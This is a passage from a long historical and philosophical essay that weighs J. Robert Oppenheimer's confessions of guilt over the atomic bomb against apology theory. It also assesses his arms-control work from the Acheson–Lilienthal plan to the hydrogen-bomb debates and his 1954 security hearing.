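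Swinburne also thinks victims have no duty to forgive even someone who has atoned fully, though that person's guilt will eventually disappear without forgiveness. He thinks it would be bad to forgive someone who does not want to be forgiven, because that treats the wrong as trivial. The survivors who met Truman in 1964 would have had this reason not to forgive him, since he told them the bombings had been necessary.

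It is harder to say who should apologise when many people took part. Nick discusses the 1994 massacre at Loughinisland in Northern Ireland, where gunmen from the Ulster Volunteer Force, a paramilitary group, killed six men in a bar. The police had suspects' names and the getaway car within a day, but the case is still unsolved. In 2016 the Police Ombudsman found that there had been collusion, and that the wish to protect informants might have undermined the investigation. Informants had also saved many lives, so Nick treats the police decision as a possible case of dirty hands.

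She thinks a police officer who warned a suspect that he was about to be arrested could apologise for the warning, but not for the whole cover-up. The lead investigator could apologise for the team, and only the government could apologise for the policy on informants. Ideally all of them would apologise, after listening to what the victims and their families need to hear.

By the same reasoning, Oppenheimer could apologise for his own advice, and perhaps for Los Alamos as its former director. Only an American president could apologise for the order to drop the bombs. Oppenheimer also could not confess on behalf of "the physicists" because, as the angry veterans pointed out, they had not asked him to.

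Another reason Smith distrusts collective apologies is that the people most to blame may hide behind the group, according to a review of his first book, *I Was Wrong*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This is a fair worry about Oppenheimer's 1947 lecture. "The physicists have known sin" attributes the sin to the whole profession, though very few physicists had sat with the Interim Committee. Oppenheimer may well have meant to include himself above all, but the sentence doesn't show that he had done anything the others had not.

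### The truth and the debt to the victims

A confession is most useful for telling the truth. Politicians who dirty their hands often lie about it too. Nick gives the example of John Major, the British prime minister, who told Parliament in 1993 that talking to the Provisional IRA would turn his stomach. A few weeks later, a leak revealed that he had been in secret contact with the group. Even if the talks were right, he owed the public an explanation, which he could give by telling them the facts.

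Some philosophers think leaders should keep such things to themselves. Richard Bellamy argues that they should wear "clean gloves" in public, because democracy depends on people's faith in ideals that no government fully lives up to. Nick replies that secrecy may be necessary for a while, but circumstances will eventually change enough for the truth to come out safely. She seems right, although many of the people who most deserved to hear it may have died by then.

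Oppenheimer only partly met his obligation to give the public a truthful account of what he had done. In 1947 he said that physicists had suggested the weapon, supported it and largely achieved it, which was true and fairly specific. But in the passage about sin, he did not mention that he had signed a report recommending direct military use. He gave Cahn a much fuller account in 1960, but for decades researchers needed his family's permission to read it, so it did little to inform the public.

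The victims need more than the facts. Nick argues that whoever wrongs people in this way treats them as if they counted for less, and that an apology can take this back. An apology also makes it harder for others to deny what happened and strengthens the victims' claim to compensation. From Ernesto Verdeja's work on apologies after political violence, she borrows a distinction between moral redress (acknowledgement, responsibility and remorse) and practical redress (compensation and reform). An apology without practical redress often seems empty.

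Money without an apology can be just as unsatisfying. Smith describes a woman whose employers fired her days after she told them she was pregnant. She had a strong legal case but did not sue. She wanted them to admit what they had done and promise never to do it again, and she thought a cash award would trivialize the injury.

Oppenheimer gave the survivors almost no redress of either kind in public. He did not name Hiroshima or Nagasaki when he spoke of sin, and he never went to Hiroshima. If he apologised to a few survivors in 1964, he gave them some moral redress, but no newspaper reported it for sixty years, so it added nothing to the public record in that time. Nick notes that the victims and the wider public may each deserve to hear an apology, but Oppenheimer never gave the same apology to both.

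### Blame and the price of dirty hands

Someone who confesses lets other people know whom to blame and for what. The confession may also give them a reason to think better of him now, but it does not change what he deserved for what he did. Someone who wants to be free of blame usually has to suffer some penalty, and Walzer compares three views of what that penalty should be for a politician with dirty hands.

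Machiavelli's prince does terrible things to found or reform a state, as Romulus did when he murdered his brother. If the prince succeeds, people praise him and forget his crimes. Machiavelli did not think that success made the crimes good, since he wrote that the prince had to learn "how not to be good". But he set no penalty for them and did not say what the prince thinks of himself.

Max Weber, the German sociologist, described a politician who takes up violence knowing he will lose his soul, and suffers for it ever after. Walzer admires this man's self-knowledge but distrusts his suffering, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". Nobody else can check how much he suffers. Walzer says we suspect such people of masochism or hypocrisy, often wrongly, but not always.

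In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian terrorists kill for their cause, expecting to be executed. They accept this punishment and die happy. Unlike the suffering of the prince and Weber's politician, their punishment is visible to other people and comes to an end. Walzer finds Camus's view the most attractive because it makes us ask what punishment would fit the crime. He compares the assassins to people who break a law in protest and accept the penalty. The state punishes protesters, but hardly anyone punishes politicians who break moral rules on the state's behalf, and Walzer could think of no authority except a priest who might do so.

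Camus's solution has two problems. A fanatic can also die happily for a murder that achieved nothing, so willingness to die does not prove that the killing was justified. Executing the assassin also does not help or compensate the victim's family.

Oppenheimer was closest to Weber's politician, because he chose when to speak about his guilt and nobody else decided what he should suffer for it. The government did punish him in 1954 by withholding his security clearance, but the hearing was about whether he was a security risk, so that punishment did not discharge his guilt over Hiroshima.

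*50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) surveys the dispute over whether people with dirty hands should be blamed or punished at all. Neil Levy thinks they are not blameworthy, because they had no genuine chance to act without doing wrong. Tamar Meisels thinks it is wrong to punish someone for doing what we wanted done. Cristina Roadevin proposes "no-fault forgiveness", which expresses disapproval of the act while recognising that the person also did something good. Peter Digeser opposes forgiving them, because forgiveness could make it too easy for politicians to pass off immoral acts as necessary. He recommends keeping a suspicious distance instead.

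Levy and Meisels make a good case if the wrong was necessary, but their argument does not apply to someone who had a better option and did not take it. If Oppenheimer could have recommended an explicit warning, he was to blame for failing to, and the necessity of some other decision does not excuse him. Digeser's advice is the safest when outsiders cannot tell whether a wrong was necessary, and they usually can't at the time.

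### Preventing harm and feeling better

Suppose a man leaves a gas tap on in a block of flats and an explosion kills his neighbour. He confesses at once and sincerely. If the gas is still running, he has to turn it off, and his confession does not make this any less urgent. His duty to prevent more harm lasts as long as the danger remains and he can do something about it.

A confession can help meet this duty if it warns people or persuades someone with power to act. Oppenheimer went to see Truman to argue for international control of atomic energy, and he may have said he had blood on his hands to show how serious he was. If so, it backfired, because Truman took it as hand-wringing. In the 1947 lecture, Oppenheimer drew no practical duty from the guilt.

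Confession may also relieve the person who confesses. Nick considers this an ordinary benefit of apologising, and thinks people with dirty hands can get it too. Confession does not seem to have relieved Oppenheimer very much. In 1965, almost eighteen years after the lecture, he still thought that his conscience should not be entirely easy.

Relief can be harmful if it comes too soon. Nick and de Wijze say tragic-remorse pushes people to justify themselves to those they have wronged and to repair what they can. Someone who has talked himself out of the feeling may also lose the motive to do either. But someone overwhelmed by guilt may be too miserable to repair anything, so some relief could help. Confessing for relief can also be hard on the listener, and a survivor who has come to discuss nuclear weapons should not have to spend the visit consoling the man who built one.

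### Scoring three confessions

This short checklist is for comparing what Oppenheimer said on different occasions. It combines Smith's four basic demands with his condition that the apology should reach the victims. Each item scores 2 if Oppenheimer met it, 1 if he partly met it, and 0 if he did not. A range means the surviving evidence does not settle the matter.

| | MIT lecture, 1947 | Words to Truman, 1945 | Meeting with survivors, 1964 |
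|---|---|---|---|
| **Did he say specifically what he had done?** | 1: he listed what physicists did, but not what he did | 0: blood on hands, without details | 0–2: no record of what he said about it |
| **Did he accept blame as his own?** | 1: he spoke of "the physicists" | 1–2: he may have said "we" or "I" | 0–2: "sorry" can mean sympathy or remorse |
| **Did he say it to victims?** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
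| **Did he offer redress or a change in conduct?** | 0 | 1: he had come to argue for international control | 0: nobody reported an offer |
| **Total out of 8** | **2** | **2–3** | **2–6** |

The scores are rough, and there is no reason to weight the four items equally. But changing the weights would not give the lecture a good score, because it does not get full marks on any item. The lecture is by far the best documented of the three and the one people quote as his confession. Oppenheimer was giving a talk about physics, though, and did not claim to be apologising.

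The 1964 meeting could have been Oppenheimer's fullest apology or hardly an apology at all, depending on words that only the interpreter reported, fifty-one years later.

### When a confession tells us anything

People can fake apologies, so it helps to know when an apology is evidence of sincerity. A confession is informative when it costs an insincere speaker more than he gains by it, and costs a sincere speaker less than she gains. Then only sincere people have a reason to confess. If B is the benefit to the speaker and C is the cost, the conditions are:

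- for an insincere speaker, C > B
- for a sincere speaker, C < B

Suppose 100 factory owners have each polluted a river. Forty are sorry and intend to clean it up, and sixty are not sorry, but their neighbours can't tell which are which. Any owner can publish a statement of regret, which costs £5,000 in embarrassment and brings £50,000 worth of goodwill. Each owner gains £45,000 by publishing one, so they all do. A neighbour who reads a statement should still think there is a 40% chance that the owner is sorry.

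If the neighbours give goodwill only to owners who also sign a binding promise to pay for the £200,000 clean-up, an insincere owner would lose £205,000 to gain £50,000, so he keeps quiet. A sincere owner was going to pay the £200,000 anyway, so signing costs her only the £5,000 of embarrassment and leaves her £45,000 better off. The forty sincere owners sign and the other sixty don't, so the neighbours can trust anyone who signs.

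But a high cost is not always enough to show sincerity. If ten of the insincere owners would each win a £300,000 contract by signing, they will sign too. Then only forty of the fifty signers are sincere, and the neighbours should put the chance that any given signer is sincere at 80%. The strength of the evidence depends on how the cost compares with what the particular speaker stands to gain.

American law both discourages and encourages apologies. Smith notes that admitting guilt can lose a case, and that some insurers cancel the policies of doctors who tell injured patients too much. Many states now stop courts from using certain apologies as evidence. California protects only expressions of sympathy, while Colorado also protects admissions of fault. These laws encourage doctors to speak, but they also make an apology less legally risky, and so weaker evidence that the doctor is sincere.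 In criminal cases, judges can shorten the sentences of people who express remorse, which gives defendants more reason to feign it. Murphy doubts that an apology is voluntary when the alternative is a longer sentence.

Oppenheimer's best-known confessions do not do especially well on this test. The lecture angered some of his old colleagues, but it also got him into *Time*, and the jibe attributed to von Neumann suggests that people thought he benefited from it. The remark to Truman lost him the President's respect. But a loss shows sincerity only if the speaker expected it, and Oppenheimer probably did not expect Truman to be so contemptuous.

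Oppenheimer's 1964 apology is better evidence of sincerity than a public confession. He gave up little by making it, but it was private, so an insincere man would have gained almost nothing from it beyond getting through an awkward meeting. Even so, sincerity alone would not show that he had said enough.

### What experiments on apologies measured

Apologies that cost almost nothing often work on the people who receive them. Smith describes a 2009 study by economists at Nottingham of customers with a grievance. Some received an apology by electronic message, which they had every reason to think insincere, and 45% of them withdrew their complaints. Only 23% of those offered cash did.

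Other experiments suggest that people do notice what an apology contains. Jennifer Robbennolt, a leading researcher on apologies in law, asked people whether they would accept a settlement offer after an accident. Some read no apology, some read an expression of sympathy, and some read an apology in which the other person accepted responsibility. Smith gives her results:

| | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
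|---|---|---|---|
| **No apology** | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| **Sympathy only** | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| **Accepted responsibility** | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

Sympathy alone left many people unsure what to do, and fewer accepted the offer than when there was no apology. Taking responsibility raised the acceptance rate by 21 percentage points.

Smith also cites a study of nineteen real medical malpractice cases. Of those in which the defendants apologised, 91% settled (presumably 10 of 11), compared with 38% of the others (presumably 3 of 8). The defendants who apologised may already have wanted to settle, so the apology may not have caused the difference.

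Smith complains that Robbennolt's full apology leaves out future conduct. The driver admits he was going too fast, but he could drive just as badly the next day and the apology would still count as full. The other two studies have the same gap, which limits what we can learn from them about Oppenheimer. All three measured how people respond to an apology, not what the apologiser does afterwards, so they cannot show whether confessing commits people to behaving better or lets them feel they have already made amends.

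They also concern much smaller wrongs. A customer who drops a complaint gives up very little, and someone answering questions about an accident gives up nothing. Neither case is a safe basis for predicting how a survivor of Hiroshima would take an apology, or what someone will do after admitting a part in more than 100,000 deaths.

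## Oppenheimer's arms-control work as an attempt at repair

Oppenheimer could also try to make up for the bomb through repair, which means compensating the people one has harmed or reducing a danger one has created. There is no sign that he compensated any survivors, but from 1945 to 1954 he worked inside the American government to make nuclear war less likely.

Oppenheimer's arms-control work did more than his speeches to meet his obligations, although most of it failed and some of his other advice probably added to the danger. The work is also weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, because he wanted to include other countries in controlling atomic energy before the bomb had killed anyone.

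### How the 1946 plan would have worked

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who then ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. Three of the others were business executives, and Oppenheimer was the physicist. In a 2018 lecture, published by the Atomic Photographers Guild as *Robert Oppenheimer*, the historian Richard Rhodes recounts that Oppenheimer gave his colleagues a ten-day course in nuclear physics and at first kept his own opinions to himself. They eventually followed his lead, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

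In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained why they had given up their first idea, which was that countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. Much of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended to do with a legal plant. Guarding a single plant of one type against theft of its uranium would take an estimated 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognise new ways of making bomb material. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

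So the consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments altogether. A new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would:

1. control the world's uranium and thorium and do all the mining. Uranium was essential because it was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction.
2. own and run every plant that could make material for bombs.
3. do all the research on atomic explosives, so that nobody knew more about them than it did.
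4. license safer work, such as medical research and some power stations, to countries and companies, and lease them the fuel.
5. spread its plants and stockpiles among different countries.

The consultants' plan would have made opening a uranium mine a violation in itself, whereas the inspection scheme required proof that the ore was going into weapons. They called this violation a "red light", because other countries could act on it without proving a motive. A secret bomb programme also needs processing plants and a weapons factory, so there would be several chances to catch it, most of them long before it produced a bomb. The consultants thought a country that diverted fuel from one of its licensed power stations might need two or three years to turn the fuel into a few weapons.

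The Authority could not have defended its plants against the host country's army, and the fifth measure was meant to deal with this. If one country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs, so all of them would start the race to build bombs from roughly the same point.

The plan had at least two weak points. The Authority was supposed to make the leased fuel safe by "denaturing" it, or adding something that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the additive with enough skill and effort, and that later discoveries might make denatured fuel usable. Readers had doubts too, and according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Groves had gathered leading project scientists to examine the question within two weeks of publication.

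The bigger difficulty was the order of events. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, which meant letting foreign geologists into the Soviet Union. The United States could keep its bombs, and go on making them, until a later stage that the plan did not specify. Acheson's committee estimated that the secrets the United States would need to share in the opening discussions might shorten another country's five-year effort to build a bomb by at most one year. This might have reassured American voters, but it gave Stalin little reason to sign.

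Even so, the plan was a serious attempt to reduce the danger. It would eventually have ended the American monopoly that Oppenheimer had helped to create. In a talk that May, reprinted in *The Open Mind* (Oppenheimer, 1955), he said the only future for atomic explosives he could regard "with any enthusiasm" was that nobody should ever use them in war. He described the plan as world government in the field of atomic energy and said countries would have to give up just enough sovereignty to make it work.

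### What Baruch changed and why the plan failed

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept most of the plan, but his one major change was to demand "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The consultants had deliberately left out punishment to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

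Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal for a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons first and add enforcement measures only afterwards. He would not give up the veto. Neither side moved much after that. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The vote made no difference, because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

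Rhodes thinks Baruch missed the point of the original plan, in which the red light was the enforcement, since any country that saw it could respond as it would to an act of war. By attacking the veto as well, Baruch guaranteed a refusal. The criticism of Baruch's diplomacy is fair, but Oppenheimer had come close to Baruch's position on the veto. In his May talk, he agreed with people who said that atomic energy could not be controlled if a veto could stop the controlling authority. He was talking about the Authority's work rather than about punishments, though Moscow probably would not have cared much about the difference.

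The original version would probably have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. He approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, this doesn't mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. One of his delegation's scientific advisers had recently warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

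In *A Japanese scholar gives her personal view on J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the political scientist Shiho Nakazawa (2023) partly blames timing for the failure of Oppenheimer's plan for international control. She points out that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whose ideas Oppenheimer drew on, had pressed for such control before the bomb existed. Oppenheimer's plan came after the United States had destroyed two cities without revealing what the weapon was, and she thinks this made Soviet cooperation very hard to win.

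If she is right, Oppenheimer had helped create the mistrust that his plan faced and that the Chicago scientists had warned about. Gromyko's verdict suggests that an earlier approach would also have failed, but Oppenheimer could not have known that when he signed the panel's report in June 1945.

### The letter about Bikini

During preparations for the UN talks, the American armed forces were getting ready to explode atomic bombs among a fleet of ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In a statement on 12 April 1946, Truman said the tests were vital for national defence, and that without them the designers of ships and aircraft would be working in ignorance (Truman Library, 1946).

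Oppenheimer wrote to Truman on 3 May to disagree. As Contingent Magazine summarises the letter, he argued that the tests would show little, since any ship hit by an atomic bomb would obviously sink. He said the navy could learn more about radiation, for much less money, from controlled laboratory experiments.

Oppenheimer's last and most important objection was that a purely military test might be inappropriate just as the United States was starting to plan for the elimination of atomic weapons. He presented this only as a concern that others had expressed, and said he had left it out of account "since I am not competent to evaluate it". This was too modest. Few people were better able to judge, because he had spent the first months of that year writing the plan that the tests might undermine.

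Truman dismissed the letter, and the tests took place in July. The second contaminated the nearby ships so badly that the military's own evaluation board compared them to "radioactive stoves" (National Security Archive, 2016). Oppenheimer may therefore have been wrong that the navy could have learned everything it needed from laboratory work. His point about diplomacy was better, and he would have done more good by making it in his own name.

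### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, what to do. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

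The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that in a hydrogen bomb, the heat and pressure of an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a scarcer form that ignites more easily. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion. Only the size of the aircraft or ship carrying the weapon would limit its power. The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but none of them would endorse it.

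Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority statement arguing that the Super's danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They argued that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". The radioactivity that a few such bombs might spread around the world also alarmed them. They believed the United States should never build one, whatever the Soviet Union did, and that its refusal might set an example that helped to limit war.

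Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate statement, which was harsher in tone but proposed a weaker commitment. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the President to tell the world that it was wrong to start developing it. But they wanted other countries to pledge not to develop it too, and according to the committee's report, some members would have made the American promise depend on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge might work even without inspectors, because anyone building a Super would have to test it and other countries could probably detect the explosion.

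To people who said that the Russians would build the weapon anyway, the majority replied that an American programme would not deter them. If the Russians attacked with a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs, so it did not need to build a Super first. This is a good argument if the stockpile would survive the attack. But the majority were too optimistic in thinking it by no means certain that the Russians would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. The Soviet Union tested a true one in 1955.

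The sentence that reveals most about Oppenheimer's guilt is in the technical part of the report, which all eight members agreed on. It says that using the Super would carry "much further than the atomic bomb itself the policy of exterminating civilian populations", which implies that the atomic bomb had already advanced that policy. Oppenheimer put his name to this as chairman, and it is blunter about the bombs' purpose than his remark about physicists and sin. The public could not read it until 1974.

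Oppenheimer had also changed his mind about what a scientific adviser should do. By law the committee advised on "scientific and technical matters", as Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952) noted in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*. In June 1945 he had signed a report that disclaimed any special competence in politics, but in 1949, when the question again seemed technical, he gave and signed a moral answer.

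Truman overruled the committee in January 1950 and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.

### More bombs of other kinds

Oppenheimer did not ask for disarmament in 1949. The first part of the same report recommended studying how to produce more material for atomic bombs, without ruling out projects because of their cost. It also called for more effort to make atomic weapons available "for tactical purposes", meaning use against armies in the field. The committee also strongly favoured "boosters", which are ordinary atomic bombs made more powerful with a little tritium.

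Tactical weapons can be defended as a kind of repair. Oppenheimer knew what atomic bombs did to cities, and if a country is going to have them, it is better to aim them at soldiers. But tactical weapons may make it easier to start a nuclear war, since a general might fire a small one when he would not dare to bomb Moscow. By 1949 Oppenheimer was helping to make atomic weapons more usable, although in 1946 he had hoped that nobody would use them at all.

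His support for the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted in 1945 to set up an atomic energy commission, is harder to defend. The bill allowed serving officers to hold senior posts and set long prison sentences for scientists who broke its secrecy rules. Many of the project's younger scientists were appalled, but Oppenheimer publicly urged Congress to pass it. He seems to have thought a flawed law passed quickly was better than a delay. In 1946 Congress instead put atomic energy under civilian control. The bill's opponents had been right to hold out, and Oppenheimer had sided with the War Department against them around the time he told Truman he had blood on his hands.

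### "Technically sweet"

In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb. *Document list*, a catalogue of declassified papers, includes their report, dated 9 March. Oppenheimer stopped opposing the programme soon afterwards.

He explained why at his security hearing in 1954. He said the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, but the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The only questions left were what to do with the weapon once they had it. He described this as a general habit among scientists, who see something technically sweet, "go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb.

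This does not fit the reasons he gave in 1949. If the Super might become a weapon of genocide, a design that was likely to work made matters worse. The majority had said it should never be produced, not that it should wait for a better design.

Oppenheimer explained his change of mind by talking about the beauty of the design, in terms that suggest he had been tempted in the same way as at Los Alamos. He could have given more respectable reasons, but he did not rely on them. The Russians could find the same design, and much of the case for restraint had rested on doubts about whether anyone could build the weapon, which had largely gone. Truman had also made his decision by then, and the country was at war in Korea.

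### The 1952 panel and the two scorpions

In 1952 Oppenheimer found one more chance to slow the arms race when he chaired a panel on disarmament for Acheson, by then Secretary of State. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, and Allen Dulles of the CIA.

The panel proposed postponing the first test of a hydrogen bomb, which the military had scheduled for 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election. Its members thought this might be the last good opportunity to agree on a ban. A country could hardly rely on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested, and a test would be too large to hide, so an agreement not to test would need little other enforcement. Bethe also wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman that September about postponing the test. Fermi and Rabi had made a similar argument in 1949, when Oppenheimer signed the other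 statement. Truman's government went ahead on schedule, and the explosion was equivalent to more than ten million tons of TNT, about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

This was a good, modest proposal. A few months' delay would have harmed the United States very little, because it was already ahead, and would have let a new president decide. But judging by his record in 1946, Stalin might well have refused a ban.

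Oppenheimer then took some of the argument to the public. In "Atomic Weapons and American Policy" (*Foreign Affairs*, July 1953), he attacked the policy of simply keeping ahead of the Soviet Union. He wrote that it would soon be "small comfort" that the Russians were four years behind, because America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not really offset their two-thousandth. He compared the two countries to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life.

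Oppenheimer wanted the government to tell Americans roughly how many bombs there were and what they could do. He thought secrecy had become dangerous because even the officials who knew the facts had nobody to discuss them with. As an example, he mentioned a senior air defence officer who had said that American policy was to protect the bombers that would strike back, but not really to protect the country.

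Oppenheimer also insisted in the essay that the growth of the arsenal was "not inevitable", since Congress could have refused to pay for it. In November 1945 he had told the staff of Los Alamos that the bomb was an "organic necessity" that scientists could not have stopped. By 1953 he treated the arms race as a choice. He described the attack on Japan as a choice too, writing of the deliberations over the bomb that "We decided that it should be used." By "we" he probably meant the country rather than himself, but he was franker here than when he later told Cahn that the decision was never the scientists' own.

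### The hearing and what it settled

In December 1953 the government suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him a list of charges. Most of them concerned his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had given him the chance to resign quietly. Oppenheimer wrote in *Oppenheimer Replies* (1954) that he would have "no desire to retain an advisory position" if nobody needed his advice, but he would not accept that he was unfit to serve.

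At the hearing, the government's lawyer, Roger Robb, asked Oppenheimer whether he had felt moral scruples about the tens of thousands of dead at Hiroshima. "Terrible ones," he replied. When Robb reminded him that he had recently called the bombing very successful, Oppenheimer answered that it had been technically successful. He said that in 1945 he had set out the arguments against dropping the bomb but had not endorsed them. He said he had developed strong moral convictions about the hydrogen bomb when he realised that "we would tend to use any weapon we had".

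Robb wanted to show that Oppenheimer's scruples were a pretence. He implied that a man who had felt them over Hiroshima and still helped to bomb it must have had some other reason for opposing the hydrogen bomb. This doesn't follow, because people can learn from what they have done, and Oppenheimer's last answer describes him doing so. In 1945 he might have believed that a weapon could be built and then kept in reserve. Since then he had watched his government use the bomb twice and plan to use it again.

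Still, he gave these answers while trying to keep his clearance, under questioning from a hostile lawyer who had secret files that Oppenheimer's side could not see. No single answer deserves much weight.

Rabi defended Oppenheimer before the board by pointing to what he had given the country. The United States had the atomic bomb, Rabi said, and "a whole series of super-bombs, and what more do you want, mermaids?" The defence was powerful, but it did not present Oppenheimer as a man who had tried to undo what he had made. The board found him loyal but still voted two to one against him, and the commission upheld the result. In *When Oppenheimer, 'Father of the Atomic Bomb,' Was Blacklisted*, Little (2017) thinks his stand on the hydrogen bomb mattered more than his Communist friends.

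In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. This cleared him of being a security risk but did not address whether his advice had been good.

### Repair from inside, or a taste for influence

The kinder reading of this record is that Oppenheimer thought he could do most to reduce the danger from inside the government, and made the compromises that an insider has to make. He may instead have mainly wanted to remain important, and given the kind of advice that would let him.

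Oppenheimer was certainly important. Nakazawa counts more than 35 organisations in which he was a leader between the war and 1954, and more than 120 television, radio and lecture appearances. He also tended to give way once the government had decided. His hedge in the Bikini letter, his support for the May–Johnson bill and his change of mind in 1951 all fit the unkind reading.

If Oppenheimer had only wanted influence, he would not have written the October 1949 report. Many powerful people wanted the hydrogen bomb, and the safe course would have been to describe only the technical difficulties. He took a risk, even though seven distinguished colleagues also refused to endorse the programme and he can hardly have foreseen that the government would use the report against him at a hearing. He took another with his 1953 essay, which he published after leaving the General Advisory Committee, when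 he could have kept quiet.

He also had an honest reason for wanting to stay. In the essay he described two men who had held high positions in the wartime project and later spoke publicly about nuclear policy. He thought their advice was useless and wrong because they no longer had access to the secret evidence. If he believed that, he would have seen giving up his own access as giving up any chance of being right. Other scientists who resigned or campaigned from outside had less to fear from being ignored because they weren't relying on officials to listen.

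An adviser who works from inside can justify almost any compromise by the good he will do later. A useful test is whether he ever risks his influence by using it. Oppenheimer did so in 1949 and, to some extent, in 1952 and 1953. But he did not repeat his objection to the hydrogen bomb when he had the chance in 1951, though he had linked the weapon with genocide. The kinder reading of his conduct is closer to the truth, but the harsher reading is also needed to explain what he did in 1951.

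### How much of it was guilt

Paul Ham, a historian of the bombings whom Little cites, isn't convinced that Oppenheimer felt remorse for Japan in particular. He thinks Oppenheimer may have seen the attacks as a necessary evil and been more worried about the next war. Nakazawa similarly thinks Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb mainly because he feared an endless arms race.

Guilt about the dead could not have given Oppenheimer the idea of international control. He had discussed it with Bohr at Los Alamos during the war, and the Interim Committee's scientific panel, on which he served, advised consulting Russia and other allies seven weeks before Hiroshima. The proposals also make sense without any guilt on his part, since Lilienthal, who had not built the bomb, signed the same Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

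Guilt is more useful for explaining how Oppenheimer pursued arms control than why he supported it. It would help explain why he talked to Truman about blood when he had come to discuss regulation, and why the committee he chaired wrote about exterminating civilians when the commission wanted to know about a weapons programme. But Fermi and Rabi used even stronger moral language in 1949, and neither is known for confessing guilt. Oppenheimer would probably have supported international control without feeling guilty, but he might not have pressed for it so hard or for so long.

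Oppenheimer had a duty to reduce the danger whether or not he was thinking of Hiroshima when he tried, so his motive matters less than it might seem. If a driver who has knocked someone down calls an ambulance because he is afraid of the police, the ambulance is just as useful. The driver's motive affects what we think of him, and perhaps whether the victim forgives him, but he has still done part of what he ought to do.

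### Whether failed repair counts

None of Oppenheimer's main proposals succeeded. Atomic energy did not come under international control, and the United States tested the hydrogen bomb on schedule.

Whether Oppenheimer deserves credit for trying depends on which obligation we have in mind. Suppose you owe someone £100 and post the money, but a thief steals it on the way. You still owe £100. Compensation works the same way, because its purpose is to give the victim something. If Oppenheimer owed the survivors anything, his work for the State Department did not provide it, and would not have even if the Baruch Plan had passed.

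When success depends on other people, a duty to reduce a danger can only be a duty to make a serious attempt. Oppenheimer could not make Stalin sign a treaty or stop Truman from testing a bomb, so we should judge his attempt by its chances at the time. A plan with a one in twenty chance of preventing a war that would kill ten million people saves 500,000 lives on average, so it is well worth attempting, even if it turns out to fail. The 1946 plan may have had worse odds, but the stakes were at least as high. In the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), a committee from the Brookhaven chapter still called it as workable a plan as anyone could devise, though they wanted the government to stop offering its own version on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

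By this standard the 1946 plan, the 1949 advice and the 1952 proposal all count as real repair. But someone trying to reduce a danger also has to avoid adding to it, so the tactical weapons, the larger stockpile and his silence in 1951 count against him. Nobody can put numbers on these, but Oppenheimer deserves some credit for the repair, though less than if he had not also added to the danger.

The duty did not end when he lost his clearance, since he was still one of the most famous scientists in the world. In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, reported by The Harvard Crimson, he said that scientists had a responsibility to make society consider the larger implications of its decisions. His example was the United States' refusal to promise to use nuclear weapons only in reprisal. He said he was not sure this had been the right decision, and that the government had almost deliberately avoided thinking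 about what it meant. He was right to raise it, though by then he could have been less tentative.

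## How other bomb scientists answered for their work

Oppenheimer advised the government on nuclear weapons until it took away his clearance. Other scientists who built such weapons knew much of what he knew and made different choices. A few objected before Hiroshima, and one left Los Alamos. Others went on to design hydrogen bombs and later campaigned against the arms race. How gravely these scientists talked about guilt does not reliably show whether they changed what they were doing.

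| | First objection | Audience | Cost | Stopped building weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
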